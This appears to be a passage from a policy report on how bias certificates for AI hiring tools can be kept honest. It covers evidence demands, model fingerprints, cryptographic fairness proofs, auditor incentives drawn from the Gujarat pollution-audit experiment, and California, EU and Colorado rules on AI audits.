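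The vendor's data and documents help an assessor find the causes of a disparity. A list of input features would show that the tool uses employment gaps, and the training records would show whose past decisions it learned from. The documents may also show that the vendor knew about the disparity and tried a better version. But they describe the system the vendor meant to build, which may not be the one employers use.

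An assessor with access to the model can check that the model applies the same rule to every applicant, measure how much each feature contributes to the score, and retrain the model without any suspect features. However, the assessor still cannot tell from the model what employers do with the scores.

Vendors resist giving access to the model because it is valuable and can leak information about the people in the training data. Companies show confidential accounts to financial auditors every year, so Franzese and colleagues go too far in arguing that companies will never use audit methods that expose the model or this information. But a vendor can reasonably insist that the assessor work on its premises and take no copy.

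### The evidence to demand

Lam and colleagues (2024) set out what an auditor should ask for in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. They all work for BABL AI, a company that has used the framework in New York City's hiring audits since 2022, so they know the practice and stand to benefit from its spread. They distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests, from indirect verification, in which the developer runs them and the auditor checks the evidence. Direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping, but indirect verification is more efficient for a company with many systems and its own audit team. Their criteria for the New York audits use indirect verification.

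Under those criteria the developer must supply, among other things:

- a definition of the tool, with every setting that users can change, its default value and the combination tested
- the dataset, a reason why it suits the purpose, and evidence that it covers a recent period (if the developer used invented test data, as some New York audits do, it must explain why real records would not serve)
- the way it collected the demographic labels or, if it inferred them, the method and the effect of inference errors on the impact ratios
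- the number of people whose group is unknown, and the size and selection rate of any group it left out as too small
- the uncertainty of each ratio, and an explanation for any ratio below 0.8
- proof that somebody with influence over the product is responsible for the risk of bias

The auditor then checks that the evidence is true, for instance by reading official communications or watching the developer's staff repeat a calculation. Lam and colleagues also want auditors to check whether the numbers reflect how people use the tool. If recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results, for example, the auditor should ask for a ratio based on that page.

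An assessor who watches a calculation can check the arithmetic but not the records used in it. For a certificate with a pass mark, the assessor should obtain the individual decisions, with names removed, and calculate the ratios independently. This takes an afternoon and removes the easiest opportunity for error.

### Keeping the result tied to the system

Theoretical work has shown that a system can pass a limited audit without being fair in use. Certifiers therefore need safeguards against systems behaving differently in everyday use than they did in the test.

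An undisclosed test set gives a better indication than a published one of how the system will treat new people, but outsiders can't inspect its questions. A certifier can publish each set after retiring it, so that critics can at least check earlier tests. If a language model runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives every question the assessor sends, so the set needs replacing more often.

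Version records are cheap and certifiers have little excuse for omitting them. Standard software can turn a model file into a short fingerprint that changes if a single number in the file does. The certificate should print a fingerprint that covers the model, its settings and, for a language model, the employer's prompt. If the vendor hosts the tool, the employer can't compute the fingerprint, but the vendor can keep a log of real decisions and the assessor can replay a random sample on the certified copy. Suppose 5% of the logged decisions differ from what that copy would have decided. The chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one of them is:

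$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 99.4\%$$

Replaying inputs works only if the tool gives the same answer each time, so testing a language model this way requires fixed settings and some allowance for variation in its answers.

Between formal assessments, the assessor can retest the system by sending test applications through an ordinary customer's account, without telling the vendor when. The vendor should agree to this in the certification contract, and the customer must be able to remove the invented applicants before a recruiter contacts them.

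### Cryptographic proofs of fairness

A vendor that wants to keep its model secret can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince another party that a statement about the model is true, while revealing nothing else about it. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a string that hides the model's parameters but fits no other set of parameters. Every later proof refers to that commitment, so all the proofs are about the same model.

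Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, give each customer a personal certificate. Along with its decision on a loan application *x*\*, the bank sends a number *ε* and a proof that:

$$\lVert x_{\text{other}}-x^*_{\text{other}}\rVert\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=f(x^*)$$

Here *f* is the model and "other" means every feature except the sensitive ones. In words, the decision would be the same for any sex, and would stay the same if the applicant's other details changed by up to *ε*. To find *ε*, the bank fixes each possible value of the sensitive features in turn, calculates a lower bound on the distance to the nearest point where the decision flips, and reports the smallest of these bounds. The customer's computer checks the proof in seconds.

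This is individual fairness, which is different from equal selection rates. A hiring tool that marks down employment gaps can do so without using sex as an input, so a woman it rejects could receive a valid certificate of individual fairness even if the tool's impact ratio were 0.6.

*Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues, 2023) proves that the developer followed a specific training procedure. The procedure builds decision trees, models that classify applicants by repeatedly splitting them into smaller groups, and limits how much each split can reveal about the protected group. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on the gap in selection rates from the model's parameters and a few population statistics, such as the difference between men's and women's average incomes. This proof needs no test set, but the limit holds only for populations that match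 those statistics. OATH checks the gap among the people who actually used the system.

| System | What the proof covers | Models | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | One decision | Very small neural networks | About 1.2 minutes per decision on German credit data |
| Confidential-PROFITT | The training procedure | Decision trees and groups of trees | Under 2 minutes |
| OATH | The gap among actual users | Scoring models, up to 42.5 million parameters | Up to 9.7 seconds per query |
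| FairZK | A limit on the gap for a described population | Simple network types, up to 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |

The times have fallen quickly, although they come from different computers and measure different tasks. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, August 2026) reported proofs for networks of 2.9 million parameters that took 5 minutes to produce and 10 seconds to check. FairProof's networks had at most ten units in their hidden layers. The newer timings are for proofs of robustness (small changes to an input don't alter the decision), a property closely related to the one FairProof certifies.

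Proving that an answer came from a particular model is still slow for large language models. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that needed 15 minutes to do this for a single answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a test on 1,000 applications would take more than ten days.

Cryptography also can't show whether the applicants' labels are right, whether the training data came from a prejudiced employer, or whether the certifier chose a sensible limit. It may be most useful for proving that the certified model made a given decision, so that nobody would have to trust the vendor's log.

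### When a certificate should lapse

Any change to the model produces a new fingerprint, so strictly speaking the old certificate no longer applies. But a full assessment after every minor repair would be wasteful and would discourage vendors from making repairs. The certifier can first run the original test set through the new version. If every decision is the same, it can transfer the certificate. If any differ, it should suspend the certificate until it has repeated the bias test, because an update can shift errors from one group to another without changing overall accuracy. A new prompt or underlying language model should count as an update even if the vendor's own code is the same.

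A new threshold can change the impact ratio even if the model stays the same, as in the ranking tool example. The certificate should therefore lapse automatically for any employer that sets a threshold outside the tested range.

Changes in who applies are harder to notice because the software stays the same. Suppose the hiring tool selects 30% of applicants without an employment gap and 5% of those with one. If 20% of the men and 60% of the women have gaps, it selects 25% of men and 15% of women, a female-to-male ratio of 0.6. At an employer that recruits new graduates, where 4% of men and 8% of women have gaps, the ratio is 0.97. At one that recruits people returning to work, where 20% of men and 80% of women have gaps, it is 0.40. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, the later version of OATH, objects to certificates based on a fixed dataset for the same reason, and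 instead checks the data that arrive during use.

A certifier without such a system can record the make-up of the test population and set limits in advance. For example, the certificate could lapse if the share of applicants with employment gaps changes by more than ten percentage points. The employer can monitor that share without knowing anyone's sex or race. The certificate also needs an expiry date to cover changes that nobody thought to monitor. Lam and colleagues ask for an analysis less than a year old, or a new one after a major update. A year is a sensible maximum for a hiring tool but too long for a chatbot whose developer replaces the model every few months.

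## Who tests, who accredits the testers and who pays

When a certificate expires after a year, the vendor has to buy another assessment, so a certifier that fails the tool may lose a regular customer. Companies in many other industries also choose and pay their own inspectors, and an experiment with polluting factories in India measured how much this affects the inspectors' reports. The alternatives to this arrangement have drawbacks too.

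### The candidates

The developer knows its system best and needs nobody's permission to examine it. Its staff can retrain the model, trace a disparity to its cause and fix it before release. But they work for a company that may not welcome their findings. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites researchers at Google who lost their jobs and could not publish their criticism of large language models, a technology that later became central to the company's plans. In-house teams also tend to examine what is easiest to measure and what matters to customers. A company that sells software to the police will listen to officers more than to the people they stop, and a hiring vendor has the same reason to put employers before applicants.

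Private auditors range from specialist start-ups to the large accounting firms. They can compare the systems of many clients, but they have only the access their contracts allow, and the client often controls what they publish. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a vendor of hiring software, which controlled the publication of an audit by the consultancy ORCAA, and conflicting accounts of the findings followed. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) lists venture capital and share prices among the main forces behind the new audit industry. A start-up with investors needs to grow quickly, which is harder if it refuses certificates.

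A firm labelled "third-party" may not be independent. The ISO/IEC definition can include a firm that the vendor pays, but *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes firms under contract to the developer, including the big accounting firms, as second-party auditors. Buyers therefore have reason to ask who chose and paid the auditor.

Accredited certification bodies, such as BSI, also depend on their clients' fees, but an outside body has checked their competence and impartiality and can withdraw its approval. Their main expertise is in auditing organisations rather than in the statistics of bias tests.

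A government laboratory can test every vendor's product by the same method without depending on any vendor for business. With the right legal powers, it could also demand access. But government testers often lack staff, and they can overlook bias for years, as the US standards agency NIST did in its tests of facial recognition. According to Raji and colleagues, the FDA has largely relied on companies' own benchmarks, run on limited past data, to assess medical devices that use AI. A government laboratory also answers to politicians, who may not want it to look for bias.

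Researchers and journalists who test a product without an invitation have no client to please and can publish what they find. Raji and colleagues credit outsiders with prompting voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits and the recall or redesign of several systems. But outsiders have no right to see the model or its data, and companies can sometimes block their accounts. Outsiders also have an incentive to look for striking results, which are easier to publish than dull ones. Companies can also use outsiders' methods in their advertising. The facial recognition company Clearview AI, while facing legal action over how it had collected its photographs, claimed perfect accuracy for every demographic group based on a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union.

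### The accreditation chain

Anyone can set up a company and sell certificates, so accreditation is meant to show which certifiers are competent. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, reads a certifier's procedures, watches its auditors at work and, if satisfied, accredits it for particular standards. The certifier then audits its clients and issues certificates that carry the accreditation body's mark. The accreditation body rechecks the certifier regularly and can suspend it if its work has deteriorated.

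ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets the rules for bodies that issue certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. *UK Sets Global Benchmark With New ISO For AI Auditors* (Quinn, 2025) reports BSI's claim that it is the first international standard for bodies that audit such systems. ISO/IEC 42006 builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which forbids certifiers from advising clients on the systems they certify. It adds requirements specific to AI. Certifiers must show that their auditors, and the people who review the auditors' work, know enough about AI and its risks, and they must allow enough time for each audit.

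The ban on advice matters because AI certifiers often sell advice. The Responsible AI Institute gave its provisional certification to ATB Financial, a member whose practice it had helped to build. That would be hard to reconcile with such a ban. Quinn reports that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and that many also develop AI. Such a firm may assess a competitor's or customer's product.

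Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 is not evidence that a certifier can measure bias. Separate standards apply to product certifiers (ISO/IEC 17065) and testing laboratories (ISO/IEC 17025). To accredit a certifier of hiring tools, an accreditation body would also need a certification scheme with definite criteria for bias, and few such schemes exist. The EU's AI Act has its own approved assessors, called notified bodies.

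The client pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditation body. In the European Union each country has only one national accreditation body, so a certifier can't shop around for a lenient one, though its clients can still choose among certifiers. The accreditation body sees only a sample of the certifier's work and is more likely to notice an auditor who doesn't understand the standard than one who understands it but applies it leniently.

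### Paying auditors differently: the Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

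Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another arrangement. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half of them for new rules in 2009 and 2010. The other half kept the old rules. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
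2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to pay for the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the *back-checks*.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

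Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the legal limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
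| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks ruled out the possibility that factories had cleaned up just enough to comply, which could also have produced a cluster of readings in that range. Under the old rules, auditors reported 7% of dust readings as over the limit, while the colleges found 59%.

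The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Firms that audited plants under both sets of rules in the same year reported compliance less often at plants under the new rules, so the reduction was not due to more honest firms joining the programme.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant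 exceeded it by less than 50%. The size of the average reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts caused the results, because every plant in the programme got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or share it with the factory. Auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win customers if their work was back-checked but they weren't randomly assigned. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth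 $7,300, mostly from cleaner surroundings.

### What carries over to AI

AI vendors that hire their own auditors create the same conflict of interest, and the remedy could be similar. Vendors of hiring tools could pay a levy into a common fund, and a public body would assign the auditors and pay them from it. Back-checks would be easier than in Gujarat, where a factory's emissions might change between visits. A frozen copy of a hiring tool, with fixed settings, gives the same answers to the same thousand applications, so if a second assessor gets a different impact ratio, somebody has made a mistake or lied.

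They would not need to be frequent. If an auditor falsifies three reports in a year and the public body repeats a random 20% of all audits, the chance of catching at least one false report is:

$$1-0.8^3\approx 49\%$$

A regulator with many audit reports could also look for impact ratios that cluster just above 0.80. Such a cluster might only mean that vendors had adjusted their tools to pass, so the regulator would have to repeat some of the tests to find out.

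Bias is harder to specify than pollution, however. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard procedure for measuring it, so the researchers could pay auditors for accuracy. An AI auditor who chose a dataset that made the system look less biased, or left out a small group, could report figures that a back-check would reproduce exactly. A similar scheme for AI would have to specify the measure of bias, the groups and the source of the data before it could reward accuracy.

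Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had more certified auditors willing to take part than the programme needed. Assigning AI auditors at random might send a specialist in credit scoring to test a chatbot. In New York City, a few firms perform many of the hiring audits, so there would be few auditors to choose from. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor must first learn a client's affairs, as in financial auditing.

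The greatest difference is in the penalties. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. Few AI vendors face anything comparable, and without a penalty, a more honest audit may measure bias more accurately but not reduce it. Gujarat's plants also had to submit audits by law, although around 30% of those in the study failed to do so in a given year. In a voluntary scheme, a vendor that is assigned a strict auditor can withdraw.

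Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent US history that even a few large firms with valuable reputations do not report reliably without oversight. Some supporters of private auditing think that auditors' concern for their reputation will be enough. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* points to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the fraudulent energy company Enron. Reputation is likely to work even less well for bias than for financial fraud, because bias seldom comes to light as publicly as Enron's bankruptcy did.

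### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that put private AI auditors under public supervision. Both let the client choose and pay the auditor.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the text of the law on "independent verification organisations", private bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating these organisations and a procedure for suspending or removing them. The agency must consider, among other things, whether an organisation has enough technical staff and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An organisation may charge those companies the market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.

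That condition rules out the most blatant kind of bargain, but it would not have prevented the problem in Gujarat, where an auditor could please a factory in the hope of being hired again. The same incentive could arise in California, because a developer that dislikes its result can go to another organisation the following year.

Audits are voluntary for developers under SB 813. Early drafts encouraged them by offering certified developers strong legal protection. One draft made a certificate a defence against claims for injury or property damage, and another made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final text, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

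*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the agency to open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must tell the agency which standards they apply, keep their records for at least ten years and give each client a report that lists deficiencies, possible remedies and any gaps in the evidence. They do not have to publish that report. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules or refer the case to the Attorney General.

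The law also bars auditors from evaluating their own work, or from taking a client in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. The fee does not count as such an interest. An audit team can't include anyone who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor could join the client as soon as the audit ends. Accountants licensed in California can instead follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting.

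Registration is a much weaker check than accreditation. Applicants must describe their methods and list any qualifications, but the law does not require them to pass an examination or show the agency a sample of their work. The registry must state prominently that a listing is not an endorsement by the state, but vendors and auditors may be reluctant to repeat this in their advertising.

### Do bias audits fall within the definition?

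Both laws define a covered AI audit as one that assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" put in place for an AI system and necessary for compliance with state law. The definition does not mention bias, so whether it covers a bias audit depends on what the auditor examines and why.

Suppose an auditor checks whether the hiring tool's vendor tests every release on men and women separately, and who approves the results. Those are internal processes, but it is arguable whether they are *necessary* for compliance. California forbids discrimination in hiring, and a law that forbids a result does not always prescribe the steps for avoiding it. The vendor could say that no particular test is compulsory, and the auditor could reply that no employer can reliably obey the law without one. An audit of whether the vendor's controls satisfy California's discrimination law therefore probably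 counts as an audit of processes necessary for compliance, especially if another state rule requires those controls.

If the auditor only runs a thousand applications through the tool and reports an impact ratio of 0.6, the audit probably falls outside the definition, because it measures the tool's results and does not assess any controls around it. The definition refers to systems implemented *for* an AI system, which suggests something separate from the tool, though the word "systems" could be stretched to include it. A New York City hiring audit would also fall outside because it serves another jurisdiction's law, and so would a voluntary certificate whose criteria are unrelated to Californian law.

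On this reading, California will regulate people who review a company's procedures for dealing with bias, but not people who measure the bias. Earlier drafts covered different audits. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the 2025 version of AB 1405 covered audits that a state statute required. A draft of SB 813 covered audits of whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security, which is closer to a test of the system itself. The agency can issue regulations, and it would be sensible to use them to settle the question before 2029. Until it does, a cautious bias auditor with Californian clients should register, since the law limits the fee to the reasonable cost of running the scheme.

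The rules for AI auditors in both laws don't seem to apply to researchers who test a system without being asked. Both laws define an AI auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party, and a journalist who tests a chatbot from the outside is not assessing the developer's internal controls.

### Support, objections and a shortage of auditors

The largest AI companies backed the Californian laws. OpenAI announced its support on the day of the signing, and Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* notes that Anthropic had endorsed them too. (The legislature had removed a state commission on AI standards from the final text of SB 813, although Gizmodo writes that the law creates one.) According to CIO Dive, OpenAI would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments. Neither Californian law obliges a developer to commission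 an audit, so supporting them placed little burden on the companies.

The software industry's lobby group BSA, which had opposed outside audits in India, opposed both bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports BSA's argument that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still being developed, which could leave companies with different rules in different places. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature. Its representative testified, according to Citizen Portal's summary, that without objective standards for judging auditors, a registry would lead to audits of uneven quality and create distrust. The chamber has a point, since publicly listing auditors whom nobody has examined may give them unearned credibility. But the registry at least gives the state a record of who is selling audits and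 a way to remove the worst of them.

Much of the political support came from concern about risks other than bias. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, presented the bill in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* as a response to threats from the most powerful AI systems. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). That law covers catastrophic risks, not bias. Bramwell complains in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) that the statute describes "a profession that does not exist". Virginia has ordered a study of how to license such auditors.

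Bias audits require different skills, including statistics and employment law, than audits of frontier AI developers, so a shortage of auditors for one does not prove a shortage for the other. But both need people who understand AI systems and don't work for the companies that build them, and frontier developers can probably pay these people more than vendors of hiring tools can.

To find out who was doing this work, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini compiled a list of 438 people and 189 organisations for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), received 152 responses to an anonymous survey and interviewed 10 industry leaders. The list included people whose work was directly relevant to auditing but who did not audit systems themselves, so the number of practising auditors was smaller, though it has probably grown since. The researchers concluded that without a clear understanding of existing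 practice or widely used standards, outsiders can hardly verify a claim that somebody has audited a system, and that such claims may make harm worse.

"Who Audits the Auditors?", a 2022 paper, recommends compulsory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings and formal evaluation of auditors, possibly with accreditation. It also recommends that companies tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them, and that auditors involve the people most at risk of harm and take account of reported harms. California has adopted a small part of this. The state will know who the auditors are, but SB 813 and AB 1405 do not give people rejected by an algorithm any right to see the auditors' findings.

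### A public testing agency

A government agency could avoid the problem of payment by doing the tests itself, as Tutt proposed for algorithms in general. Its staff would earn the same salary whether a tool passed or failed. It could also use one method for every vendor, publish the failures and require vendors to share confidential material. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields from finance to health care and found that all of them gave auditors some access to non-public information. Outsiders who test AI seldom have that access.

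Staffing is the most obvious objection. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill in the US Congress, proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. If a country had 1,000 hiring tools in use and each took one person three weeks to assess, testing them all every year would take about 65 people. Testing systems for lending, insurance and chatbots would take more. Raji and colleagues observe that public inspectors with limited capacity tend to respond to complaints or visible risks instead of inspecting everyone. That works better for nursing homes than for hiring tools, because few applicants would know to complain.

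A single agency would also impose a single view of what bias is. The Justice Department's opinion on disparate impact and the White House's order on "woke AI" show how much a new government can change the official definition in the United States. An agency may then have to drop a test or suppress its results, while a private certifier can keep its criteria. Private certifiers can also give in to political pressure, but they are less likely to all do so at once.

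Governments can get much of the benefit with a smaller agency. As in Gujarat, private firms could carry out the audits while a public body assigned the firms, paid them from a levy and repeated a random fifth of their audits. If one person can repeat two audits a week, the 200 repeat audits for those 1,000 hiring tools would take two or three people instead of 65. Setting the measures and running the fund would need more staff, but still far fewer than testing every tool.

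Back-checks would not reveal that the agency had told everyone to measure the wrong thing. To discover that mistake, the agency would still need researchers who test products without permission. A law protecting them from being sued for this testing would cost almost nothing.

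## The legal consequences attached to a test

Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat mainly at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was likely to close. A bias test also needs consequences if developers are to act on it. Lawmakers have tried four approaches: requiring a test before sale, treating testing as evidence in a lawsuit, ordering companies to publish their results, and making companies liable for discrimination while leaving testing up to the companies.

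### A test before sale: the EU AI Act

From December 2027, vendors must complete a conformity assessment before selling a new hiring tool in the European Union. The AI Act requires developers of hiring tools and other high-risk systems to look for, prevent and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act does not specify how large a gap between groups is too large.

Most of these developers will assess themselves. The rules, on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, depend on what the system is for:

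| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Tools for hiring, education, credit, law enforcement, migration, courts and critical infrastructure | The developer alone |
| Biometric systems, if the developer has fully applied the official European standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | Whoever that law prescribes |

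The hiring tool's vendor would follow the Act's internal control procedure, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The vendor checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the tool as the documents describe. In ISO/IEC terms, this is a declaration. If the vendor's test shows an impact ratio of 0.6, the vendor also decides whether it has done enough to address it. A public authority can disagree later, but by then the tool may have rejected thousands of people.

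A notified body examines the same two things, the quality management system and the technical documents, and returns for surveillance, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*. The developer may choose any notified body, as under the old arrangement in Gujarat. But if a biometric system is for the police, for immigration or asylum authorities, or for the EU's own institutions, a public authority takes the notified body's place and the developer can't choose its assessor.

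The Commission has the power to extend outside assessment to hiring tools and the other self-assessed systems. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether the notified bodies have enough staff. The first will be hard to judge because developers hold most of the evidence.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if a system goes on learning after sale, expected changes that the developer described in its original documents don't count as substantial.

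### The draft European standard on bias

Developers can meet the Act's general requirements by following a harmonised standard, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, a developer that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the developer meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise.

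Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, reports that the Official Journal cited the first such standard, which covers quality management, on 14 October 2026. The draft on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment the same month. Napolitano argues that its interpretation of fairness will effectively determine what compliance means. That seems right for hiring tools, since a vendor that assesses itself would otherwise have little guidance beyond a general duty. As noted earlier, the draft's definition of bias refers to what the provider and deployer themselves do not want.

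Until harmonised standards exist or the Commission issues specifications in their place, a developer of a biometric system such as facial recognition needs a notified body to assess it. Once the standards are available, a developer that applies them will not need one. Finishing the standards will therefore reduce outside checking. This is easier to defend if the standard on bias sets definite tests and limits than if it mostly asks developers to write down their own.

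The standards are late. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked for a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be ready by the end of 2026. A small group works faster but gives fewer people a say in what counts as fair. *Standardised bias?* questions the legitimacy of leaving such choices to standards bodies. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, took up a related concern in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

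### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Its main stated reasons were that the standards were not ready and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would apply the rules.

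The amendment also clarifies that a vendor who lawfully sold at least one copy of a tool before the deadline can keep selling the same model without an assessment, as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly, the full requirements apply.

This gives vendors a reason to release tools early and then leave them unchanged. Suppose the hiring tool's vendor launches it in November 2027 and later discovers that it marks down applicants with employment gaps. Removing employment gaps from the model's inputs and retraining it might count as a significant change, which would trigger the assessment that the vendor avoids by doing nothing. The Commission could remove this obstacle by issuing guidance that bias corrections don't count as significant changes.

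### Testing as evidence: California

Since 1 October 2025, California's civil rights rules have made the testing of hiring tools relevant in court, although the state does not require employers to test them. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) presents the rules as clarifying how existing law applies to automated decisions.

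Under the central provision, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant both to a discrimination claim and to the defence. Fox Rothschild's *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists what a court can consider, including the quality, recency, scope and results of the testing, and the employer's response to the results.

An employer that tested the hiring tool last month, found the ratio of 0.6 and stopped using the tool would have good evidence of care. An employer relying on a three-year-old test of an earlier version would have very little. If an employer found the ratio of 0.6 and kept using the tool, the test result would be the rejected applicant's best evidence against the employer.

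The title of Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* describes the rules' effect, though "mandate" is a little strong because the rules don't fix how much weight a test carries. An employer can be liable for unintentional disparate impact, so even a careful test may not protect the employer if the tool still disadvantages women.

The rules also require employers to keep their records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years, according to Akin's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025). If an applicant sues an employer that never tested for bias, the applicant's expert can use these records to run the test. The rules are less useful against the company that built the tool. Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025)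 reports that the council left the state legislature to decide how much liability developers should face.

### A duty to publish

New York City requires employers to publish the results of bias audits, and fines them for a missing audit but not for a bad result. Under such a rule, any consequences of a bad result have to come from the people who read it. A lawyer who sees an impact ratio of 0.6 can look for rejected applicants to represent, and a rival vendor can mention the figure to customers.

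How useful disclosure is to readers depends largely on what the law makes companies publish. Colorado's 2024 act would have required public statements about how companies managed the risk of discrimination. A company could have written one without revealing any selection rates, and readers could not have used it to compare two tools.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado replaced its ambitious 2024 act, SB 24-205, with a more modest law before ever applying it. The 2024 act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It covered decisions about employment, housing, lending, health care and other important matters. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists impact assessments and a yearly review of each system for discrimination among the duties. According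 to HR Dive, deployers also had to repeat the impact assessment within 90 days of a modification.

Industry opposed the act and Governor Jared Polis had reservations about it, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Legislators postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the act in federal court, and the US Justice Department intervened. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The state's attorney general had confirmed that he would not enforce the act while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*.

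Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it. The text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* shows how much of the earlier act has gone:
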